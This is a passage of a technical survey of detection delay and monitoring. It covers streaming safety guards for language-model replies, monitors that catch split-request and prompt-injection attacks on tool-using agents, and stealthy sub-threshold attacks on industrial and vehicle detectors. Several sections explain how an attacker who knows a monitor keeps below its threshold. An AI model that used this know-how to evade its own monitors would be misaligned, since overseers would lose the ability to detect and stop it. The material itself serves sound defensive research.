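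Zibakhsh and colleagues tested all three guards on 813 unsafe replies. They set each guard's threshold so that at most 5 percent, and then at most 1 percent, of 1,703 safe replies caused an alarm. The delay is the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe passage and the alarm.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies detected at 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
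| Delay at 5% false alarms | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Unsafe replies detected at 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Delay at 1% false alarms | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Extra time per token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

ToRA's figures are averages over three training runs, which is why its delay can be a fraction of a token.

The stricter limit on false alarms makes every guard miss more unsafe replies and react more slowly. The small model in this test produced 181 tokens a second with Qwen3Guard-Stream running, so holding back the newest 17 tokens would delay the text by less than a tenth of a second. But 17 tokens is the guard's median detection delay, so this would give it enough time for only about half of the unsafe replies it detects, or roughly 30 percent of all unsafe replies.

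SingProbe's low detection rates are partly due to how the thresholds carried over to new text. At the 5 percent setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 8.6 percent of safe replies from a different collection and ToRA 8.3 percent, but SingProbe only 4.8 percent. SingProbe was in effect held to a stricter threshold, and the gap in detection rates would probably be smaller if all three had the same false-alarm rate on that collection.

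The choice of test set also affects how the detectors compare. The 813 unsafe replies come from the Qwen Team's own test set, and Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream to mark where unsafe text begins in ToRA's training data. On a test set built by the Sing Team, SingProbe had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.928 for ToRA. SingProbe had an advantage there because the same language model had labelled that test set and SingProbe's training data.

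False-alarm rates depend just as much on the test. The Sing Team ran SingProbe on replies to mathematics problems, programming tasks and other ordinary requests, and it wrongly flagged an average of 0.01 to 0.04 percent of the replies. These requests rarely come close to a forbidden subject. A real service also receives harmless questions about medicines, weapons in fiction and computer security, which are much harder to tell from attacks.

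### Predicting harm before it appears

A detector that waits for unsafe text is always slightly late. Kavumba and colleagues instead train their guard, StreamGuard, to predict whether a reply is about to become harmful. For each partial reply in the training data, four language models write four continuations each. A safety classifier scores the 16 completed replies, and the average becomes the target:

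v̂ₜ = (1/16) Σ O(prompt, reply so far, continuation m)

where O is the classifier's score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the sum runs over the 16 continuations. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most continuations are harmless. A sentence that is clearly leading up to dangerous instructions gets a high target before the first instruction appears.

The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6 percent of the same 813 replies in time and missed 4.9 percent entirely. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9 percent in time and missed 7.9 percent. Their false-alarm rates on a set of safe replies that resemble unsafe ones were almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.6 percent.

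An alarm counts as "in time" here if it comes at any point up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. In 91 percent of the replies, the first unsafe sentence is the opening one. A guard that reacted to the harmful prompt and ignored the reply could therefore do well on this test. The Sing Team designed its own test set partly to avoid this problem. It includes harmful prompts that the model refuses, and replies with long safe passages before the unsafe part.

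*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that some guards react too early. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies. The guards Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B often raised the alarm well before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to guards reacting to individual keywords. Their own guard, which tracks features inside an existing safety classifier, raised alarms closer to the marked tokens. The team chose replies in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, so the difference may be smaller on more ambiguous text.

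An early alarm on a harmful reply could come from a correct prediction or from a suspicious word. The best way to tell which is to test the detector on similar replies that remain safe.

### When a language model takes actions

A language model can also work as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a file system. Each use of a tool is a tool call. An agent's mistakes are harder to undo than a bad reply, because nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it.

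*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers two attacks on agents. In a split request, also called a decomposition attack, the user divides a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads while doing an honest user's task, such as an email or web page.

Some researchers argue that a monitor should raise its alarm within a "harm window". The window opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. It closes at X, the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal.

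In one example, a user leads an agent through a password theft over 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14. The window for a timely alarm opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

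The best monitor is the one that solves:

maximise P(E ≤ t* ≤ X | attack), subject to P(any alarm | no attack) ≤ 0.1

where t* is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The limit means that at most 10 percent of harmless conversations may cause one.

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated conversations to test this. The median window was 10 messages long for split requests but only 2 for injected instructions, because an agent that follows an injected instruction usually acts on it straight away. A monitor that checked only every tenth message would miss most 2-message windows.

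The table shows results for four monitors based on the same language model, Gemma 4. "Caught" means the monitor raised an alarm at any point in a harmful conversation.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests caught | Alarm in window | Injections caught | Alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | over the limit | over the limit |
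| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

For requests split across messages, reading the whole conversation raises the share of attacks caught from 78 to about 95 percent. Sequential tests have the same advantage over tests of single inputs. Reading the whole conversation also takes more computation. Unless it can reuse earlier work, a monitor that rereads everything after each of 72 messages reads 2,628 messages in total.

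What the monitor judges matters more for injected instructions. The monitor that looked for harmful intent in the conversation could not keep its false-alarm rate below 63 percent, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The harmless conversations in this test also contained the injected instruction, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that looks for harmful text therefore finds it in both harmful and harmless conversations, while one that judges the agent's actions can tell them apart.

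For split requests, nearly all the alarms outside the window came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as failures because an early alarm interrupts the agent before it has done anything harmful. That may be too strict, since an early alarm still stops an attack. At the same limit on false alarms, the better monitors stopped most split requests before the agent completed them. When the researchers counted alarms up to four messages before the window as correct, the scores of the five monitors they checked rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

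Early alarms are a drawback when the agent would have refused anyway. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the point where it had originally complied. With most of the language models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions raised an alarm in 28 to 48 percent of these copies. Some operators may want to know about such users, but an automatic block would add nothing to the agent's refusal.

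The figures for alarms inside the window are probably too high because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same conversations they report results for. Choosing them on separate conversations lowered the scores for split requests by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the window is also partly a matter of judgement. Language models marked where it began, and when two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5 percent of them.

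A single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real agents may behave differently. The main tests also didn't include attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to avoid it.

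## The case for limiting what undetected attacks can do

Most of the tests described so far used attackers who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know about it can mount a stealthy attack, which keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold. No detector can rule this out, because a threshold low enough to catch every such attack would also cause constant false alarms on normal inputs.

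Every detector has a detection rate of zero against an attacker who can always keep the attack below the alarm threshold. If the engineer lowers the threshold, the attacker weakens the attack until it falls below the new one. Accuracy and AUC can't show which of two detectors is better in this situation. But a weaker attack usually does less harm, so some researchers judge a detector by the worst harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

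Limiting what undetected attacks can do is most useful when harm is a matter of degree. A water tank will not overflow just because one reading is a centimetre too low, so a detector that limits undetected false readings to small errors gives useful protection. The approach is less useful for a face-recognition lock, where one undetected image is enough to open the door.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends the zero-alarm attack, which stays at or below the detector's threshold, as a benchmark for designers because it shows the worst lasting effect an attacker can have. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the system, which few real attackers have, so the result is an upper limit on the harm. A zero-alarm attack also suppresses the usual false alarms, and an operator who is used to one an hour might notice a day without any. A more careful attacker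 would trigger alarms at the normal rate. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) compares the impact of these "hidden" attacks with that of zero-alarm attacks.

Newer detectors can also miss attacks. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) prove that their detector rarely misses an attack with at least a certain energy, but their proof doesn't cover weaker attacks. In their experiments, the detector performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM test.

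### Harm per minute against false alarms

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues turned this view into a measurement. For each threshold, they calculated the mean time between false alarms and the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows the smaller deviation. The attacker in this calculation controls a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump or valve), knows everything about the detector, and designs a new attack for each threshold.

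The detectors they study use a model of the physical process to predict the next reading, then score the reported value by its difference from the prediction. Suppose a tank's water level is 500 mm and the inflow raises it by 1 mm a second. After one second the model predicts 501 mm, but the attacker reports 500.5 mm. The next prediction starts from this false value, so the attacker can subtract another 0.5 mm. After ten minutes the sensor reports 800 mm when the true level is 1,100 mm, although no reading differed from its prediction by more than 0.5 mm.

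Urbina and colleagues work out the largest false reading an attacker can send at each step without being detected. If the detector checks each difference between the reported and predicted values against a threshold τ, the attacker can report a value τ away from the prediction every time. CUSUM subtracts a constant δ from each difference and adds up the results, so the attacker can reach the threshold in one step with a difference of τ + δ, but after that each difference can be no larger than δ.

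### How much room two detectors leave

In the earlier Gaussian example, a detector that allows one false alarm an hour needs a threshold of 4.19 if it tests each frame separately. CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from every score and has a threshold of about 11.2. Suppose the attacker replaces the reading completely and can therefore set the score exactly, without noise. The table shows the largest total score the attacker can reach without an alarm. This total measures the harm when small errors add up, as they do in the tank.

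| Length of attack | Single-frame threshold | CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 | CUSUM designed for an attack of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 4.19 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 frames | 42 | 16 | 15 |
| 100 frames | 419 | 61 | 47 |
| 1 hour (72,000 frames) | 302,000 | 36,000 | 1,270 |

Over 100 frames, the single-frame test allows almost seven times as much harm as the ordinary CUSUM. But for attacks of up to three frames, the single-frame test is stricter, because CUSUM lets the attacker use the whole 11.2 at once. An engineer can run both tests to limit both sudden jumps and slow drifts, but has to raise both thresholds slightly to keep the combined false-alarm rate at one an hour.

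The difference between the two tests grows when false alarms must be rarer. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the total for 100 frames rises from 419 to 555 under the single-frame test, but only from 61 to 68 under CUSUM.

The last column comes from choosing the shift that CUSUM is designed for. For a design shift θ, a threshold h and an attack of n frames, the undetected total is at most:

nθ/2 + h/θ

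A small θ reduces the steady allowance but increases the one-off amount. For an attack lasting n frames, the best choice is θ = √(2h/n), which limits the total to √(2hn). An attack that lasts 100 times as long can then do only ten times as much harm. The engineer doesn't know the attack's length in advance, but a mixture of bets on several shifts comes close to this limit. With 16 candidate shifts, one of them near the best value, the limit for 100 frames rises from 47 to about 53.

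*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for control systems. With false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 percent per reading, the upper limit on the lasting error is at least twice as large for a single-step test as for CUSUM. These limits exist only for stable systems, because in an unstable one an attack that raises no alarms can make the error grow without limit.

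### Tests on water and power systems

Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier detectors and found that most tested each reading separately. They compared this approach with CUSUM on a room-sized water-treatment plant, on recordings from a US water utility, and in a simulated power grid.

One stage of the treatment plant keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The team began with crude attacks. When they faked a high pH so that the pump kept running, both kinds of test raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore its "off" command and report that it had stopped, only CUSUM raised an alarm. They also tried several random attacks, and CUSUM caught them all, which would have given it a perfect score in an ordinary evaluation.

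The stealthy attacks were much more successful. An undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes with a linear model of the plant, but needed more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model. No model could prevent this indefinitely. The plotted results also cover detectors that raise a false alarm at least every two minutes or so, far more often than most operators would accept. Making false alarms rarer would let the attacker do more without being detected.

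The results for the plant's water tank were better. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker must make the reading 0.3 m too low to cause an overflow. The team tested 20 undetected attacks, which lasted about 40 minutes on average. Under the single-reading test, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was low enough to cause very frequent false alarms. CUSUM prevented overflows with a false alarm about every 170 minutes, an estimate based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

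The utility's recordings came from a network with more than 100 controllers. The team could not attack a working water supply, so they calculated how far an undetected ten-minute attack could have shifted the recorded signals. CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations. Predicting one signal from a closely related one reduced the deviations further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

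The grid simulation tested attacks on actuators, which are harder to hide than false readings. An attacker can report any value for the grid's frequency, but can't fully control the real frequency, because it also depends on how much electricity people use. The simulation assumed the attacker knew future demand perfectly, which made the attack easier. CUSUM was better here too, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

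The type of controller also made a large difference. A proportional controller responds only to the current error, and with it the attacker could hold the frequency well away from its target of 60 Hz. A proportional-integral controller also responds to the sum of past errors, and it brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. The frequency could still deviate widely for a time, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators. The choice of controller made no long-term difference against false sensor readings.

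These limits hold only if the attacker cannot falsify everything. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into any state. The score then stays near zero, so no threshold limits the harm.

### Keeping the threshold unpredictable

An attacker who stays just below the threshold has to know where it is. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, suggest choosing it at random from a fixed set at the start of each period. The attacker knows the system, the possible thresholds and their probabilities, but not the current threshold. For a mean time T between false alarms, the defender's cost is:

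cost = c/T + harm from an undetected attack

Here c is the cost of a false alarm. Umsonst and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the defender isn't sure what the attacker wants. They derive the exact condition under which the best strategy is to choose at random, and show how to calculate the probability of each option.

Suppose the single-frame detector uses a threshold of either 4.19 or a stricter 3, and the harm equals the score the attacker holds. At 20 frames a second, a fixed threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds. If the detector instead uses 4.19 in 71.6 percent of periods and 3 in the rest, an attacker who aims for 4.19 succeeds only 71.6 percent of the time, so the expected harm is 0.716 × 4.19, or 3. The attacker can do the same expected harm without risking detection by staying at 3. False alarms come about every 127 seconds on average, and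 the expected harm is no higher than with a fixed threshold of 3.

The improvement over a well-chosen fixed threshold is modest. A fixed threshold of about 3.36 would also cause a false alarm every 127 seconds, but allow a harm of 3.36 instead of 3. The benefit is greater if an attack must last several periods. An attacker who held 4.19 for ten periods would have less than a 4 percent chance of never meeting the stricter threshold.

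Umsonst and colleagues model a single period and assume that the attack finishes before the threshold changes. They also assume that a detected attacker achieves nothing, which holds only if the alarm comes early and the fallback works. The random choice happens inside the detector, which has the practical advantage of not disturbing the process.

### Adding a secret signal to the controls

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during each attack. A detector that only checks whether readings look normal is unlikely to catch this, because the replayed readings were recorded during normal operation.

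In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) develop a defence in which the actuators add a small, secret random signal to their normal commands. If a pump runs slightly faster than the controller commanded, the true flow should rise slightly too, but a replayed recording of earlier flow readings won't contain the new signal.

Detecting a weak signal takes time. Suppose the secret signal changes each reading by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, while ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. The detector can multiply each prediction error by the secret signal and average the results. The average should be 0.04 for honest readings and zero for replayed ones. The detector needs about 650 readings, or 11 minutes at one reading a second, to separate these values by five standard deviations. Doubling the secret signal reduces the number of readings to about 180 but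 disturbs the process more.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under certain conditions, false sensors can remain undetected only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero. This holds even if every sensor is false and they all cooperate. By contrast, CUSUM allows an attacker a fixed error in every frame forever. But a short, large distortion is still possible under the zero-power limit, because a few minutes of distortion do not change an average over unlimited time. How much harm the attacker can do before the alarm still depends on the detection delay.

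The proof assumes that the plant follows a known linear model, that the communication network is secure and that no attacker controls the actuators. An attacker who controlled them would know the secret signal and could add its expected effect to the false readings. The method also can't distinguish a compromised sensor from a broken one.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to sensors that send out their own energy, such as radar and the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed. In one of their simulations, a false wheel-speed reading makes a car skid off an icy road. Their defence, PyCRA, varies the sensor's outgoing signal at random and checks whether the response changes to match. An attacker needs physical equipment to produce a false response, and that equipment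 can't react instantly.

PyCRA can also briefly weaken the outgoing signal, so that the attacker takes longer to notice a change. PyCRA assumes that the attacker cannot reach the sensor or alter the object it measures.

### Predicting harm instead of unfamiliar inputs

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring safety directly, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In one simulation, a neural network that balances a pole on a cart often kept it upright even when changes to gravity and the pole made the movements very unlike those in training.

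Their monitor predicts the next five positions of a vehicle from the last five and calculates the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. For collisions, this margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required distance. The monitor then compares the predicted margin with its recent errors. If 90 percent of recent predictions overestimated the margin by less than 0.15 m, a predicted margin of 0.10 m triggers an alarm.

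The allowance for errors changes as the vehicle drives, using a method called adaptive conformal prediction:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

Here δₜ is the share of recent errors that the allowance may leave uncovered, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success). Each miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so in the long run the allowance covers 90 percent of errors, whatever the inputs are.

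The guarantee is weaker over a short drive. For 200 steps, the formula guarantees only about 79.5 percent coverage on average, and the misses could all occur at the most dangerous moments. In the tests, the measured rate of safe operation dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

To avoid too many alarms, the monitor also saves cases it predicted badly, trains additional predictors on them, and selects the predictor that best fits the current movement. The table compares this complete version with one that uses only the original predictor. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

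| Simulated test | Original predictor: recall | Original predictor: precision | Complete monitor: recall | Complete monitor: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car in a corridor, 5 of 21 laser measurements missing | 48% | 100% | 94% | 76% |
| Race car with five other cars | 82% | 71% | 98% | 59% |

The complete monitor misses far fewer collisions, but about two in five of its alarms in the race-car test were false. In both tests, warnings came almost five steps ahead on average, and five is the maximum this design allows.

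Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the vehicle's position, the map and every obstacle without error. None of the tests included an attack, and the missing laser measurements affected the controller but not the monitor. In the braking example, the attack falsifies the distance to the car ahead, so a monitor that used the same distance would predict a safe stop. The method can reduce alarms about harmless unfamiliar inputs, but to protect against attacks it needs a source of information that the attacker can't alter.

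### Stopping an agent after too many violations

A monitor can also count harmful outcomes and stop the system when there are too many. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that an assessment that ends before deployment can't by itself limit the harm from an attacker who stays inactive until the assessment is over. Singh therefore tests a monitor that keeps running while an AI agent works.

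The monitor uses the betting method described earlier, with bets on many possible rates of security violations. If normal operation causes violations in at most 20 percent of tasks, a bet that the true rate is now 50 percent is multiplied by 2.5 after each violation and by 0.625 after each clean task. The monitor stops the agent permanently when the total value of the bets reaches 1/α times the starting amount, so the chance of ever stopping a normal run by mistake is at most α.

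This rule also limits an attacker who knows it and can see the current total. For H tasks and a normal violation rate of p₀, the number of violations above the normal rate is at most:

√( ½ H (log(H/α) + ε) ) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀) / (4p₀)

With p₀ at 0.2 and α at 0.05, the limit is about 22 extra violations in 100 tasks and about 258 in 10,000. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, much like that of a well-designed CUSUM. A monitor that bets on only one rate has no such limit, because an attacker can choose a rate that is above normal but too low for that bet to make money.

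Singh compared the monitors in 48 sandboxed deployments of 24 tasks each. The attacker knew the rule and saw the current total.

| | No monitor | Bet on one rate | Bets on many rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violations per deployment | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |

The monitor with many bets stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments. Neither monitor stopped any of the 48 deployments in which the attacker was inactive.

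By a rough estimate, about 70 percent of the many-bet monitor's reduction in violations came from stopping the agent early. The agent carried out an average of only 12.21 of its 24 tasks. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, that alone would have reduced violations to about 6.1. The rate per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31.

The monitor needs a reliable record of violations, and it can count a violation only after it happens. It can limit a long series of small losses, but if a single violation sends out stolen data or injures someone, the harm is done before the monitor has any evidence.

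## Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback still has time to work. Before the deadline, the system has to capture the input, run the detector, gather enough evidence and start the fallback. For a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, these steps have to satisfy:

sensing + running the detector + gathering evidence + brake response ≤ (d − v²/2a) / v

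The right-hand side is the time until the brakes must be working at full force. The stopping distance, v²/2a, already accounts for the braking itself.

### The braking car's time budget

In the braking example, the car travels at 26.9 m/s towards a stopped car 100 m ahead. If the fallback is to brake fully, at 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 26.9² / 16, or about 45 m. The deadline for the alarm is therefore 2.0 seconds, or 40 frames, which is the time the car takes to cover the other 55 m.

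Only part of that time can be used to collect evidence. Suppose the camera takes 50 milliseconds to capture and deliver an image, and the brakes take 200 milliseconds to reach full force. The autoencoder detector needs another 19 milliseconds when it uses five redrawn images. This leaves 1.77 seconds, or 35 frames.

The table repeats the calculation for a start at 60 m, as when a bend hides the stopped car, and for a wet road where braking reaches only 5 m/s².

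| Start | Braking | Stopping distance | Time to deadline | Frames left for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8 m/s² | 45 m | 2.0 s | 35 |
| 100 m | 5 m/s² | 72 m | 1.0 s | 15 |
| 60 m | 8 m/s² | 45 m | 0.55 s | 5 |
| 60 m | 5 m/s² | 72 m | none | none |

Moving the start from 100 m to 60 m shortens the distance by 40 percent but leaves only a seventh of the frames. In the last row, the car hits the obstacle even if the detector raises the alarm immediately.

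These figures are conservative because they assume the car keeps its full speed until the alarm. In the braking study, the attack made the controller brake too gently, but the car still slowed. If it slows at 3 m/s² from the start, the deadline at 100 m on a dry road increases from 2.0 to 4.3 seconds.

With 5 or 10 redrawn images, the autoencoder detected the strong attack on the distance estimate after 1 to 6 frames on average, well within the 35 frames available at 100 m. At 60 m, where the limit is 5 frames, the settings that averaged 1 or 4 frames were fast enough, but the one that averaged 6 was too slow. The delays for rain, between 12 and 21 frames, were all within the dry-road limit at 100 m, but only some were within the wet-road limit of 15 frames.

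The wet-road limit is relevant because rain in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulator changed only the picture, not the car's grip. The comparison is still rough because they counted the delay from the moment the rain exceeded the training range, when the distance estimate was still fairly accurate. In the run they illustrate, that moment came two seconds into the approach.

The detector's threshold also adds to the distance travelled before braking. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) treats safe braking by a small robot as a function of its speed, its distance from a roadblock and the detector's threshold. At full speed, the car travels another 1.35 m for each extra frame of delay.

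### Why the average delay misleads

A detector whose average delay is within the deadline can still raise some alarms too late. If the deadline is 5 frames and the detector raises its alarm after 1 frame in 80 percent of attacks and after 16 frames in the rest, its average delay is 4 frames, but one attack in five causes a crash.

The spread of delays depends on the type of detector. The CUSUM in the running example takes 19 frames on average to detect a shift of 1. Another detector could have a better score but test each frame separately, with a 1 in 19 chance of catching each attacked frame. Its average delay would also be 19 frames. The table gives a rough estimate, assuming independent scores, of how often each detector would be too late for the three deadlines.

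| Frames available | CUSUM: late | Single-frame test: late |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4% | 15% |
| 15 | 64% | 44% |
| 5 | over 99% | 76% |

CUSUM does better than the single-frame test at the longest deadline but worse at the other two. Its delays cluster around the average because it has to build up a total, whereas the single-frame test sometimes raises the alarm on the first frame and sometimes misses fifty in a row.

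The average delay also leaves out attacks that never raise an alarm. The share of attacks with no alarm by the deadline avoids both problems, because it counts late and missing alarms equally as failures.

### A study of detection latency

Researchers rarely report even the average detection delay. In *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024) reviewed 17 conference papers on detecting attacks and errors from system data and found that only three included any measure of time.

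They define latency as the time from the start of an attack or error to the first data point that the detector correctly flags. Because a missed attack has no latency, they also report the sequence detection rate, the share of attacks or errors that the detector flags at least once. One correct flag is enough because it can trigger the response.

They tested five detectors on two data sets. ROSpace contains 1,173 attack sequences against an embedded system for public transport. The attacks either probe the system for information or flood it with traffic. Arancino contains 5,273 sequences from a small industrial computer, each with one of eight deliberately introduced errors.

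On ROSpace, the best detector, XGBoost, classified 92.7 percent of data points correctly but detected only half of the attacks. A few flooding attacks contain hundreds of thousands of data points each, so a detector that recognises them can miss many short attacks and still have high accuracy. By contrast, for one of the Arancino errors, XGBoost flagged only 31 percent of the abnormal data points, but those points were spread over 84 percent of the sequences.

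Allowing more false alarms usually reduced the average latency but sometimes increased it. With a lower threshold, a detector can catch attacks it previously missed, and if it catches them late, they raise the average. Suppose a detector catches five of ten attacks, each after 1 second. If a lower threshold lets it catch the other five after 9 seconds each, the average rises from 1 to 5 seconds, although no attack takes longer to detect than before. With a deadline of 5 seconds, the share caught in time stays at 50 percent.

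Arancino has such a deadline, because Puccetti and Ceccarelli assume that the system fails 5 seconds after an error begins. But they made the errors easier to detect by inserting copies of each abnormal data point at one-second intervals, which stretched the errors to about 14 seconds. The measured latencies therefore can't be compared directly with the deadline. The strictness of their limit on false alarms is also unclear, because they describe it as one false alarm per 100 data points, but their formula gives the share of alarms that are false.

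### Holding back each input or running in parallel

Gated output holds back each answer until the detector has finished, so it delays the answer to every normal input too. A passive monitor runs in parallel and avoids this delay, but the system acts on at least one adversarial input before any alarm.

Whether to wait for the detector before acting on an input depends on how much harm one input can do. A single adversarial input can open a face-recognition lock, and a delay of a few milliseconds is hardly noticeable there, so waiting is clearly better. In the braking car, one altered frame does very little. If it makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3.8 m/s² for 50 milliseconds, the car ends up only 0.065 m/s faster than it should be.

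If the system held back a frame for 19 milliseconds, the car would travel about half a metre at full speed, which might be acceptable. If it held back six frames to accumulate evidence, the car would brake on information 0.3 seconds old, after travelling 8 m. A vehicle therefore has to accumulate evidence in parallel with driving. A language-model service can hold back its text while it accumulates evidence, because the text isn't urgent.

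A parallel detector can fall several inputs behind. The autoencoder with 20 redrawn images takes about 75 milliseconds to check a frame, but a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. Two processors working on alternate frames would let it check every frame, but each result would still arrive after the next frame, because adding processors doesn't shorten the time each check takes.

The connection to the detector can affect the alarm's timing more than the detector itself. Paul and Zuzak's detector takes 871 milliseconds over a slow connection to a second chip. In that time, a car's camera would take 17 more frames, which is already more than the wet-road limit allows.

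### Running time on embedded hardware

Published running times are mostly measured on desktop computers and usually given as averages or medians. For a vehicle, the relevant figure is the worst-case execution time, the longest the software can take on the vehicle's own hardware. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "worst case" only for a maximum that has been proved or established exhaustively. The longest time measured in a test is only a lower limit on that maximum.

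Running times vary even on a desktop. The driving model that Cai and Koutsoukos tested took a median of 2.45 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.31, about 35 percent longer. Their detectors' times varied by about 6 percent at most. If a car's computer were three times slower, the autoencoder would take 56 milliseconds even with five redrawn images, too slow to keep up with the camera. The SVDD detector, which maps each image to a point, would take 7 milliseconds.

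Gu and colleagues recommend measuring slack, the deadline minus the computation's finish time, and counting how many deadlines in a row the system misses. Consecutive misses are especially serious for a detector that accumulates evidence. One late frame in every seven would barely delay the detector on the dry road at 100 m, but five late frames in a row would use up the whole allowance at 60 m.

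### Chips built for detection

Engineers have tried to speed up detection with special hardware. *DeepFense* (2017) describes what it calls the first complete hardware-accelerated defence of this kind. The defence adds defensive networks beside the protected model and adjusts their design to the time, energy and memory available. DNNGuard instead used a dedicated classifier, which *HASI* (2021) describes as expensive.

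*Ptolemy* (2020) reduced the delay by using the protected network's own behaviour as it computes its answer. Its least accurate version was more accurate than DeepFense with 16 extra networks, and added 89 percent less delay than DeepFense with one extra network. *Ptolemy* made both comparisons on small photographs, using its own reimplementation of DeepFense. *HASI* adds noise to the model during its computation to separate adversarial inputs from normal ones, and detected 86 percent of attacks on one image classifier and 88 percent on another.

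Recent designs are small and fast. Paul and Zuzak's power-based detector fits on the same microcontroller as the model. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor on a reprogrammable chip that decides in two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds. The monitor checks eight numbers, such as the image's average brightness and the model's confidence, against the normal ranges for the predicted class. That time doesn't include calculating the numbers, which the prototype does on an ordinary processor.

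Despite this speed, TERMon detects adversarial images poorly. With false alarms on about 1 percent of normal images, it flagged 16.1 percent of successful PGD attacks and 1.3 percent of successful FGSM attacks. Sateesan and Dushku tried a more complex statistical test on the same eight numbers, and it did even worse on PGD. They conclude that the numbers contain too little information about these attacks.

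Combining evidence across frames could help if an attack alters every frame. Assuming independent flags, the first-order formula gives an average of about 37 frames for a CUSUM test on TERMon's flags to detect PGD with one false alarm an hour. That is slightly more frames than the braking car has at 100 m on a dry road. Detecting FGSM would take nearly half an hour. The chip's speed barely affects either delay, because nearly all of it comes from waiting for more frames.

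TERMon is much better at detecting damage to the model's stored weights, which affects every input until someone repairs it. In the ten damaged models that lost accuracy, it flagged between 66.5 and 100 percent of inputs. If it raises an alarm when it has flagged two of the last three inputs, it has at least a 99 percent chance of detecting even the least obvious of these cases within twelve inputs, or 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second.

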